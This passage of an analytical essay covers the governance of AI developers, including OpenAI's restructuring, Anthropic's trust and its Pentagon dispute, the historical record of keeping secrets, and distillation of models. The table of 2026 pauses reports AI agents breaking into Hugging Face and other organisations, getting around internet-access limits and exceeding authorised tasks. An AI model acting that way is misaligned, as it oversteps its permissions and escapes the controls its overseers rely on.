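| Total profit paid out | Charity's share with the cap | Charity's share with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | nothing | $130 billion |
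| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $100 trillion | $99 trillion | $26 trillion |

The new arrangement is better for the charity if OpenAI is only moderately successful, but the old one was much better if OpenAI built something that dominated the economy, which is the case Hibbard had in mind. The foundation has a right to more shares if their price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, so the last figure may be too low. OpenAI had also reportedly loosened the cap before abolishing it.

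The foundation's stake has probably shrunk since. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI files confidential IPO registration with SEC*. If the new shares diluted everyone equally, the foundation now owns about 22%, worth roughly $190 billion at that valuation. Its right to appoint directors does not depend on the size of its stake.

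OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026. It said a listing might be a while away because some things it wanted to do were "likely easier as a private company", according to a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*. Los Angeles Times' *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s IPO plans mean for the future* (2026) reported that OpenAI had raised more than $185 billion since its founding and was still not close to making a profit. Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion* reported that OpenAI was also discussing selling a stake to the US government, one of the institutions Hibbard feared.

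Musk sued OpenAI in 2024 to hold it to its original purpose, and in February 2025 he led a group that offered $97.4 billion for the charity's assets, which the board refused. A court dismissed the lawsuit in 2026 because he had filed it too late, The Paypers reports. The ruling therefore did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its donors. Musk was an awkward defender of the charity, since he owned a competitor and had once wanted control of OpenAI himself. But an ordinary donor would have had little chance of enforcing the founding promise if one of the richest men in the world could not.

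### DeepMind asks Google for independence

DeepMind, a London laboratory, sold itself to Google in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. Its founders obtained Google's promise not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and to have an ethics board oversee its use. Google never announced who was on the board.

DeepMind's leaders spent years asking Google for more independence. They proposed a legal structure like that of a non-profit, arguing that no single company should control powerful AI. Google ended the talks, and DeepMind told its staff in April 2021, the *Wall Street Journal* reported the following month. Google could make this decision alone because it owned all of DeepMind's shares and could appoint or dismiss its managers.

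DeepMind also needed its parent company's money. It lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt that year. Its researchers could have left, as OpenAI's nearly did, but few other backers would have covered losses on that scale in those years.

Google merged the laboratory with its own AI research group in 2023 to form Google DeepMind. In 2024 about 200 of its employees signed a letter asking Google to end its military contracts, but Google did not end them. In February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to use AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. An ethical condition in a sale gives little protection if the buyer later owns everything and nobody else can enforce the condition.

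### Who can dismiss whom at Anthropic?

Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI before its board dismissed Altman, and they designed a different arrangement. Their company was a public benefit corporation from the start. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explained that this form let directors consider the public interest but did not make them accountable to the public. The company therefore created a trust, whose five members have no financial stake in Anthropic, and gave it the power to elect some of the directors. The lawyers who drafted the arrangement wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that this power would grow until the trust elected a majority of the board.

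Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its November listing, divides the votes among five classes of shares:

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the other directors |
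| A | Public investors, among others | One vote per share on general matters |
| N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few matters only |

The trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It would have to install directors willing to do it. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the founders control the remaining seats, and each continuing founder has one vote on how to use their special share. If a simple majority of the founders is enough, four people can outvote all the public shareholders together.

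The trust's power also depends on the people it is supposed to check. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* said early on that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. According to Longterm Wiki, a site that collects facts about AI organisations, the rules that applied from November 2025 allowed changes to the trust's powers with either a vote based on 75% of the founders' voting stock or 85% of all voting power. The listing brought new rules, and Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can still overrule the trust. He expects the trust to run Anthropic only after enough founders have left, and he thinks its members are better suited to ordinary corporate oversight than to AI safety.

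If the trust dismissed Amodei against the wishes of the other founders and most of the staff, the founders and staff might not need to threaten to leave, because they could change the rules. The trust is much stronger when the founders disagree or when employees share its concerns. It has elected directors such as Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, but nobody has reported it removing a director or overruling the founders. It is unknown whether it could do so and keep the company together.

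Anthropic's November listing protected the founders from a hostile takeover, since nobody can buy a majority of the votes. It also gave the company a large cash reserve. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expects to keep about $117 billion from the listing and a concurrent private share sale. A developer with that much cash can withstand a dispute with its investors for longer than OpenAI could in 2023.

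But the listing also added pressures. Employees can now see every day how a decision affects the value of their shares. Suppliers have become more closely involved. Google bought about $10 billion of shares and Broadcom about $1 billion, and Broadcom also offers to lend Anthropic money to pay for the equipment it supplies. According to the Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), the company will probably spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience while it spends billions. Investors who lose patience cannot vote the founders out, but they can sell, and a low share price would make the next round of chips harder to pay for.

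Under Delaware law, shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation can also sue over whether its directors properly weighed profit against its public purpose, and they never need to own more than $2 million of its stock between them to do so. People who own no shares cannot bring such a case, even if the company's AI is likely to harm them. Anthropic has warned investors that its public purpose may lead it to delay or give up profitable opportunities, and this warning should help its directors if someone sues them for being too cautious.

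### The pledge to pause

A company can also bind itself with a promise. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company promised not to train more capable models until it had the safety measures the policy required for them, and to pause if its safety work fell behind.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told *Time* magazine that Anthropic would not help anyone if it stopped training models while its competitors raced ahead. The company also said that it often could not tell clearly from its tests whether a model had become dangerous, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company might be unable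 to achieve the strictest security measures alone.

Anthropic's policy let the board make the change after consulting the trust, which had no veto. The company had made the pledge to itself, so the people who made it could decide that it no longer made sense.

Their argument has some force. If the most careful developer stops and the others do not, its customers and some of its researchers will move to less careful companies, and the frontier will advance almost as fast as before. The same would have happened at OpenAI in 2023 if the staff had moved to Microsoft. But every developer can make this argument about the others, and if they all accept it, none will pause. The pledge was also most valuable in a close race, when a company would be most tempted to carry on. Under the new policy Anthropic may pause only when it is far ahead, which may seldom happen with five large developers competing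 at the frontier.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic similarly says in the prospectus that it will not slow the pace of AI on its own, beyond letting outside evaluators work inside the company. It also says that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to automate the improvement of AI.

### When developers held back in 2026

Developers did stop work several times in 2026, even without a binding promise. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, during a test of their hacking ability. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its own models had broken into three organisations during tests. The pauses that followed appear in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and reports by Axios, Reuters and the Press Trust of India:

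| Date in 2026 | Developer | What it held back | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI | Internal work on its new model, GPT-6 Astra, that did not meet stricter controls | It could not rule out that the model had reached its highest risk level for hacking |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and its largest planned training run until 28 August | The attack on Hugging Face |
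| 31 August | Anthropic | Outside tests of hacking ability, and riskier training exercises for several weeks | The break-ins at three organisations |
| By 25 September | OpenAI | All other training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models | An agent in training had got around limits on its internet access |
| 28 September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In tests, the model did not reliably stay within the tasks it was authorised to do |

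The dates are when each event was announced, except for the release, which is dated by the first report of it. The Associated Press instead linked the September pause to OpenAI's discovery that its agents had probed US government websites during the summer.

These cases suggest that a developer can sometimes pause despite competition. OpenAI gave up a release that would presumably have earned money, and it said it would resume training only when confident in additional safeguards. But most of the pauses with a known length were short, and a developer loses little ground to its rivals in a short pause. If the ability of AI doubles every four months, a rival that keeps working gains about 8% on a developer that stops for two weeks, and a factor of eight on one that stops for a year.

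The companies also had commercial reasons to stop. A model that attacks strangers' computers exposes its developer to lawsuits and frightens its customers. A company doesn't need a charity or a trust to recognise these risks. Meta has neither, yet Mark Zuckerberg, who controls it through his shareholder votes, said in September that it had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. The pauses are therefore good evidence that owners will stop when their AI disobeys them, but much weaker evidence of what they will do when an obedient AI would benefit them at everyone else's expense.

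### The government as a customer

Anthropic's most serious conflict over control was with the US military. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

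That autumn the department insisted on the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address.

Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave the company until five o'clock on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on the military. Or he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which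 lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. The judge later noted that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even if unrelated to the military. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. OpenAI said the agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, although it accepted the principle of all lawful uses.

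The ban on contractors was far more dangerous to Anthropic than losing the contract, which was worth well under 1% of its revenue that year. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all work for the military, and Anthropic rents compute from all three. If they had followed Hegseth's order literally, Anthropic would have lost the machines it runs on. Five customers provide about a quarter of its revenue, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, so the ban could have done serious damage by scaring away even a few companies.

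Anthropic challenged the government in two courts, because the department had relied on two different laws. It won in California and lost in Washington:

| | District court, California | Court of appeals, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law the department used | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Latest ruling | 27 August 2026, mostly for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the department by two votes to one |
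| Main reason | The government was punishing Anthropic for its criticism | The law covers what a supplier does, whatever its motive |
| Effect | Strikes down the designation under this law and the ban on all business with contractors | The department can remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in their work for the military |

The courts saw Anthropic's control over Claude differently. The California judge, Rita Lin, found that Anthropic cannot access its models once the military is using them in a secure system. It cannot see what the department does with Claude, and it had no technical means of enforcing its two contractual prohibitions. The majority in Washington looked at how Anthropic makes the model. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as writing that the department "reasonably feared" that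 Anthropic might design Claude to refuse military tasks. Both points can be true, since a developer can shape a model's behaviour in training and still lose control over how a customer uses it.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think the law allowed the government to blacklist a contractor for "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, arguing that Congress was worried about hostile foreign suppliers and that the ruling could expose almost any government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later the full court had not decided, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels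 Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would agree to hear the case.

Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, also argued that control of military operations belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Hibbard might have agreed that elected officials, not a company's founders, should decide such things. But he wanted a democratic government to restrain the owners of AI, whereas this company was trying to restrain the government's surveillance of its own citizens. In 2025 two state attorneys general had used the law to protect a charity's control over AI, and a few months later federal officials used it to punish a company that would not give them all the control they wanted.

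Anthropic kept its two prohibitions, and the department bought AI from other companies, so the refusal limited the military's use of Claude but not its use of AI in general. Anthropic could withstand the consequences because the department was a small customer and a court struck down the wider ban. It would have found it much harder to refuse a demand from Amazon or Google, which provide its compute and own some of its shares.

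## How well have secrets about powerful technologies been kept?

A careful developer that keeps control of its own company can still have its AI stolen by somebody less careful. In November 2009, when LessWrong readers were collecting questions for Yudkowsky, one reader asked what SIAI was doing about this. The reader expected that once AI was nearly ready, governments would notice, spy on the researchers, steal the code before anyone had made it safe, and launch it first.

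In *Less Wrong Q&A with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, filmed that December, Yudkowsky skipped this question but gave a related answer. He said that if too many people understood how to build AI, one of them would use the knowledge to throw together a simpler version that destroyed the world. The knowledge therefore had to stay in a group "small enough that there is not one defector", a precaution that addresses betrayal by members but not theft by outsiders.

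Other readers answered for him, some saying that cranks typically worry about people stealing their ideas and that SIAI was more likely to fall behind the rest of the world than to have its ideas stolen. One argued that thieves seldom bother with abstract ideas, and that Apple and Microsoft had taken only ideas that Xerox was neglecting. Another pointed out that a spy would have to believe both that AI could take over the world and that SIAI could build it. A third asked why an organisation that understood enough to steal the AI wouldn't already have a better-funded project of its own. The questioner replied that nobody could consistently believe that AI was both the most important thing in the world and too unimportant to steal.

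Obscurity probably protected SIAI in 2009, but it would have faded as the project came closer to success, and today's frontier developers are not obscure. Rivals may also steal even if they have their own projects, and those rivals are best able to use what they take, as the Soviet Union showed in the 1940s.

In 2013 Wei Dai replied to a defender of MIRI who had suggested protecting unpublished results with the kind of security that had mostly worked for the Manhattan Project and the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking service. Dai answered that the economics of information security greatly favour the attacker, so a defender has to spend much more than an attacker. The usual explanation is that a defender must close every gap while an attacker needs only one. If a laboratory has 100 entry points and each has an independent 99% chance of being secure, the chance that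 all of them are secure is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A small charity could hardly outspend a foreign intelligence service. It could try to work unnoticed instead, but Dai thought this would make it harder to recruit.

An outsider can steal a secret, an insider can disclose it, or someone who never had access to it can discover it independently. Guards and encryption help prevent theft, and careful recruitment helps prevent disclosure, but none of these measures prevents independent discovery.

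### The atomic bomb

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933 and applied for a patent the next year. The War Office turned the patent down because it saw no reason for secrecy. In 1936 Szilard assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

Szilard did not yet know which element would sustain the reaction when he patented it, so one participant in the 2009 discussion gave the patent too much credit in suggesting that his precaution might have kept the bomb from the Nazis. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann made the missing discovery, nuclear fission, in Berlin in December 1938 and published it in January 1939. Physicists in several countries quickly saw that it might make a chain reaction possible. Szilard urged his colleagues to stop publishing, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused, and in April 1939 it reported that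 each fission released enough neutrons to set off others.

Szilard had more success with a narrower secret. In 1940 he persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists tested less pure graphite, got a discouraging result and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this slowed the German project, which had other problems.

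Secrecy could also reveal that a project existed. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that the leading American researchers had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin.

Most of the 130,000 people on the Manhattan Project did not know what they were making, because its managers divided the work so that each person learned only what the job required. The project's security officers still handled more than 1,500 cases from 1943 on in which secret information had reached someone who was not supposed to have it. Even so, the American public learned what the factories were for only after the bombing of Hiroshima.

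Stalin knew about the American atomic bomb project long before Harry Truman was fully briefed on it. Truman received his first full briefing on 25 April 1945, after he had become president, and by then Soviet intelligence had been getting reports for more than three years. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had fled to Britain, began passing secrets to the Soviets in 1941. He joined the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in August 1944, and by the following summer he had described the design of the plutonium bomb in detail. Theodore Hall, a physicist still in his teens when he arrived, and David Greenglass, a machinist, also spied there. None of the three knew that the others were spying.

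The United States set off the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, in the Trinity test. The Soviet Union tested a close copy on 29 August 1949, just over four years later. American officials had expected a longer lead. Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the Manhattan Project, had said it could last up to 20 years. In the summer of 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) still thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was 1953.

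In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), David Holloway estimated that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years. In 1951 Soviet scientists tested a bomb of their own design that was lighter than the copy and nearly twice as powerful, which suggests that they could have built a bomb without Fuchs only a little later. They had to check what the spies sent, in case it was false. They also had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium, and these tasks largely determined how long the project took.

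Software is different because a spy who copies it gets the finished product. A thief who stole an AI's weights would still need chips to run it, but would not have to repeat the research or training.

Robin Hanson, an economist who often debated Yudkowsky, considered the Manhattan Project's secrecy unusual even for wartime, and noted that attempts to stop the spread of encryption and supercomputers had not worked for long. Someone on LessWrong replied that four years would be a very long time in an intelligence explosion. If AI's ability doubled every four months, a four-year lead would amount to 12 doublings, making the leader's AI about 4,000 times as capable. A secret about AI might therefore matter a great deal even if it lasted no longer than the secret of the bomb.

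### Cryptography in the 1970s

Hibbard supported his fourth premise, that breakthroughs reach the powerful, by saying that a government had seized work on cryptography in the 1970s. The American government did try something like this, but mostly failed.

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can forbid an inventor to publish or discuss an invention described in a patent application. Anyone who disobeys can go to prison for two years. In April 1978 the government issued secrecy orders to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, for an encryption device, and to a group of Seattle inventors led by Carl Nicolai, for a machine that scrambled voices on the radio. Davida's university protested, newspapers took up both cases, and the government withdrew Davida's order within about two months and the Nicolai group's by October.

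The year before, an NSA employee had invoked a different law in a letter to a professional society for engineers, warning that researchers who presented papers on encryption might be breaking the rules on exporting weapons. Martin Hellman of Stanford University presented his group's work anyway, and nobody prosecuted him.

These cases show that a government may try to suppress a breakthrough by outsiders, as Hibbard said. But they are poor evidence that it can keep the breakthrough for itself, at least when the inventors have a university's support and want to publish. The government has had more success with inventors who depend on it. In recent years, more than 5,000 secrecy orders have been in force at a time, many of them on work by its own contractors.

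IBM is a better example for Hibbard. By 1974, while designing a cipher that became an American standard, its researchers had discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of breaking ciphers. The NSA already knew about the technique and asked IBM to keep it secret, which IBM did until two academics had discovered it independently and published it in 1990.

British government cryptographers kept an even more important discovery secret. Until the 1970s, people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Public-key encryption lets a person publish one key that anyone can use to encode a message, and keep private the only key that can decode it. It now protects most purchases and private messages on the internet. James Ellis, who worked at Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), realised that such a system was possible, and two younger colleagues found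 practical methods. GCHQ made their work public in December 1997, long after outsiders had reinvented all of it.

| Discovery | Found in secret | Published by outsiders | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of public-key encryption | James Ellis, GCHQ, 1970 | Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, 1976 | 6 years |
| The method now called RSA | Clifford Cocks, GCHQ, 1973 | Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, 1977 | 4 years |
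| The method now called Diffie-Hellman key exchange | Malcolm Williamson, GCHQ, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 2 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, 1974 | Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, 1990 | 16 years |

GCHQ's staff kept their secret for 27 years, but a handful of academics with little money found the idea independently after only about six. One of them, Ralph Merkle, was still a student when he began working on a similar idea in 1974. Many more people now work on AI, and they have far more money, so we might expect them to rediscover each other's ideas sooner. But rediscovery can still take a long time when few people are looking in the right place, as it did with IBM's secret, which outsiders took 16 years to find.

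Four discoveries are too few to give a reliable average, and they are not a random sample. If a government discovered something in 1970 that nobody has since published or rediscovered, it would not appear in the table.

By 2021 Yudkowsky thought that others would rediscover even a well-kept secret. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he said that a few cooperating projects could not stop somebody else from building a deadly AI "3 months or 2 years later". He thought even a few major governments could not prevent this unless they were willing to risk nuclear war. In 2009 he had hoped that a small group could keep the necessary understanding to itself. If he was right in 2021, others would soon work it out even if every member of the group stayed loyal.

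### How often do insiders talk?

The physicist David Robert Grimes tried to estimate how long a group of people can keep a secret. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), he wanted to show that conspiracies as large as a faked Moon landing would soon have been exposed.

Grimes supposes that each person has the same small chance, p, of exposing the secret in any year. The chance that one person stays quiet for a year is 1 − p, and the chance that all N people do is (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one person talks is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes treats this as the average number of exposures per year, and assumes that they happen at random and at a steady rate. The chance that somebody has exposed the secret after t years is then

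L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

He estimated p from three secrets that insiders did expose. He chose the value that would have made exposure an even bet by the time it happened:

| Secret | People who could have known | Years before exposure | Estimate of p, per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The NSA's mass surveillance of the internet | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 |
| The Tuskegee study, which left Black men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 |
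| Faulty forensic evidence at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

He used the lowest figure, about 4 in a million, to give the conspirators the best chance of keeping their secret. At that rate, a team of 30 has about a 0.012% chance of exposure each year, or about 0.1% over 10 years. A group of 5,000 has about a 2% chance each year, or about 10% over 5 years. With the FBI figure, the chance rises to 7% for the team of 30 over 10 years and 97% for the group of 5,000 over 5 years.

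These results seem to support SIAI's preference for a small team, but the estimate of p is very uncertain. Grimes counted the NSA's whole staff, though far fewer people knew about the surveillance programme that Edward Snowden, a contractor, exposed in 2013. If only 3,000 people knew, the estimate should be ten times higher. On the other hand, Grimes used only three secrets, all of which had been exposed, and including secrets that people kept would lower the estimate.

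The formula can also give an impossible result if the group shrinks as members die. Using the current number of members can make the chance that the secret has already come out fall over time. Grimes published a correction later in 2016. This problem does not arise when the group's size is constant, as in the two examples above. The formula also limits the chance of exposure in the first year to 63%, however many people know the secret, because it does not allow the average number of exposures per year to rise above one.

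Grimes left out theft and rediscovery because he was interested in conspirators who give themselves away. For an AI project they may be much more important. Suppose a team of 30 keeps a secret for 10 years and faces a 5% chance of theft each year. Suppose also that outsiders take four years on average to make the same discovery, which is the average gap for the three GCHQ discoveries, and are equally likely to do it at any time. The chances that the secret survives are roughly these:

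| What could go wrong | Chance that the secret survives 10 years |
|---|---|
| Disclosure by an insider | 99.9% |
| Theft | 60% |
| Independent rediscovery | 8% |
| All of them together | 5% |

Perfect loyalty would barely change the last figure. The rates of theft and rediscovery are only illustrative, but a small team has to worry about both risks even if it trusts every member completely.

### Secrets that lasted

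The best evidence that large organisations can keep secrets comes from intelligence services. About 9,000 people worked at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime code-breaking centre, near the end of the Second World War. Most people in Britain knew nothing of its success against German ciphers until 1974, when a former intelligence officer published a book about it with official permission. At Grimes's lowest rate, a group that size would have had about a 65% chance of revealing the secret in the 29 years after the war, or somewhat less because some of its members died during that time. Bletchley Park therefore kept its secret better than the formula predicts, but not by enough to refute the formula.

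Large leaks are also rare compared with the number of people who could cause one. Soon after Snowden's disclosures, a LessWrong user guessed that only 10 or 20 people had leaked secrets for ethical reasons in the previous two decades, although about five million Americans had security clearances, including half a million outside contractors. Twenty leaks among five million people over 20 years is 0.2 per million people per year, a twentieth of Grimes's lowest estimate. At that rate, the chance of a secret shared by 5,000 people being exposed within 5 years would fall from about 10% to 0.5%. This rate may be too low, because many people with a clearance never see anything worth leaking, and the count excludes people who leak for money or out of loyalty to another country.

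The sceptic was replying to another user, who hoped that fear of leaks might slow down a secret AI project. That user argued that if only a handful of people were clever enough to build AI, and many of them were known to dislike authority, the project's leaders might not dare to trust them. The sceptic saw no evidence, beyond anecdotes about people like Alan Turing and Richard Feynman, that clever people are more rebellious than others. The other user answered that one leak can be enough to alarm an organisation. After Snowden, the NSA began requiring two people to be present for access to some sensitive files, and tightened its vetting. The user expected the stricter vetting to slow recruitment and exclude some good people. A developer that wants to protect its AI faces the same choice between security and speed, and competition gives it a reason to choose speed.

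Several of the best-kept secrets were hidden from the public but not from the Soviet Union. While Bletchley Park was reading German messages, John Cairncross, who worked there, passed some of them to the Soviet Union. American code-breakers began working on Soviet messages in 1943, in a project later called Venona, which helped to identify Fuchs. The government didn't reveal Venona until 1995, but Soviet spies had learned of it by the end of the 1940s. In 1978 a former CIA employee, William Kampiles, sold the Soviet Union the manual for America's newest spy satellite for $3,000.

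Bletchley Park and Venona would count as successes for decades under Grimes's formula, because no insider told the newspapers. But spies and the governments they inform both have good reason to stay quiet, so a low rate of public leaks is weak evidence of how often rivals obtain a secret. Governments have kept powerful technologies secret from ordinary citizens much more reliably than from the other governments most able to use them.

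## How much of today's most advanced AI leaks, and how fast?

A rival could steal a finished AI model by copying its weights, but it can also learn a great deal from a developer without stealing any files. How much a leak helps depends on what leaks and on what the recipient already has:

| What leaks | Who can use it | What else they need |
|---|---|---|
| The knowledge that something is possible | Other capable developers | A method of their own, and the compute to try it |
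| Research ideas | Developers with skilled staff | Data, engineering, and compute for training |
| Abilities, through distillation | Developers that already have a fairly good model | Large numbers of the stronger model's answers, and some compute for training |
| Access to an unreleased model | Anyone who can log in | Nothing, until the developer cuts them off |
| Weights | Anyone able to run the model | Chips, which are expensive for a leading model |

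Most of these leaks mainly help organisations that already own or rent many chips. This fits Hibbard's fourth premise, that breakthroughs reach the wealthy no matter who makes them. But some of those organisations publish their own weights, which spreads what they have learned much further.

### Knowing that it can be done

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI hid most of this reasoning from users but announced that o1 did better with more reinforcement learning and more time to think, so other developers knew that the approach worked. A little over four months later DeepSeek released R1, which Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs* (2026) describes as closely resembling o1 in its behaviour. DeepSeek also published R1's weights and an account of how it had trained the model.

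DeepSeek may have copied as well. The NSA, CISA and FBI claim in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that DeepSeek had been distilling American models since at least late 2024 to train R1 and V3. They call V3's widely cited $5.6 million cost misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek's researchers said in 2025 that they did not deliberately train on OpenAI's outputs, although the web pages they collected contained some.

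The agencies' dates are inconsistent. They say DeepSeek distilled American models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the models they list include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out the next month. The original V3 and R1 were public by the end of January 2025, before most of the listed models existed. The agencies may mean the updated versions that DeepSeek released later. If so, the list does little to explain how DeepSeek matched o1 so quickly.

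### Ideas that leave with employees

In the clearest proven theft of AI secrets, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages about the chips and software in the data centres where Google trains and runs AI, and had founded a company in China while still working for Google. The documents did not include a finished model. To benefit from them, someone would have had to design and manufacture chips and build a data centre, which takes years and a lot of money.

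Other accusations are unproven. In August 2025 Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied secrets about its Grok models shortly after accepting a job at OpenAI. The next month xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that it had hired several xAI employees to obtain xAI's secrets. In February 2026 a judge dismissed the first version of that complaint because it described misconduct by the employees but not by OpenAI.

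Employees can legally take a lot of knowledge with them. An engineer who changes jobs may not take files, but she will remember which experiments failed, and California, where most of the leading developers are based, does not enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor. In the summer of 2025, Meta hired researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for its new superintelligence laboratory, and made Shengjia Zhao, who helped create ChatGPT, its chief scientist. Nobody has measured how much knowledge spreads this way, but it probably spreads faster between American developers than between the United States and China.

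### How distillation works

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, calls the model being copied the "teacher" and the model that learns from it the "student". A developer sends the teacher many questions or tasks, saves the responses and trains the student to produce similar ones. The student doesn't get the teacher's weights, and it must already be a fairly good model before this training starts.

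Distillation is about 20 years old, and developers routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. In 2019 researchers at Hugging Face distilled BERT, a Google language model, into one that was 40% smaller and 60% faster but kept 97% of its performance, Techzine reports. In October 2024 OpenAI was still encouraging developers to distil its leading models through its own service.

Developers object when a competitor distils their models without permission. They particularly want to protect a model's reasoning, which can contain information that the final answer leaves out, according to OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*. A student learns how to solve a problem more easily from the full working than from the answer alone.

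### What the developers allege

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through a total of more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Anthropic, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In June it told US senators that Alibaba had carried out nearly 29 million exchanges since April (Constantin, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, 2026). By September its count for Alibaba was more than five times as high, though it covered slightly different months.

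Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accuses seven Chinese companies and gives counts for five of them. Dividing each count by the number of days gives a rough average, assuming the company kept going throughout the period:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
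| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu, also called Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Anthropic says that the sixth company, SenseTime, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and that the seventh, MiniMax, set up a shell company that sold access to American models. Anthropic believes the shell company was meant to collect such conversations.

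Anthropic also claims that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own. If so, they also leaked their customers' secrets to Anthropic, which says it received surveillance records from a user probably linked to the Chinese military, and working passwords for a Russian government database.

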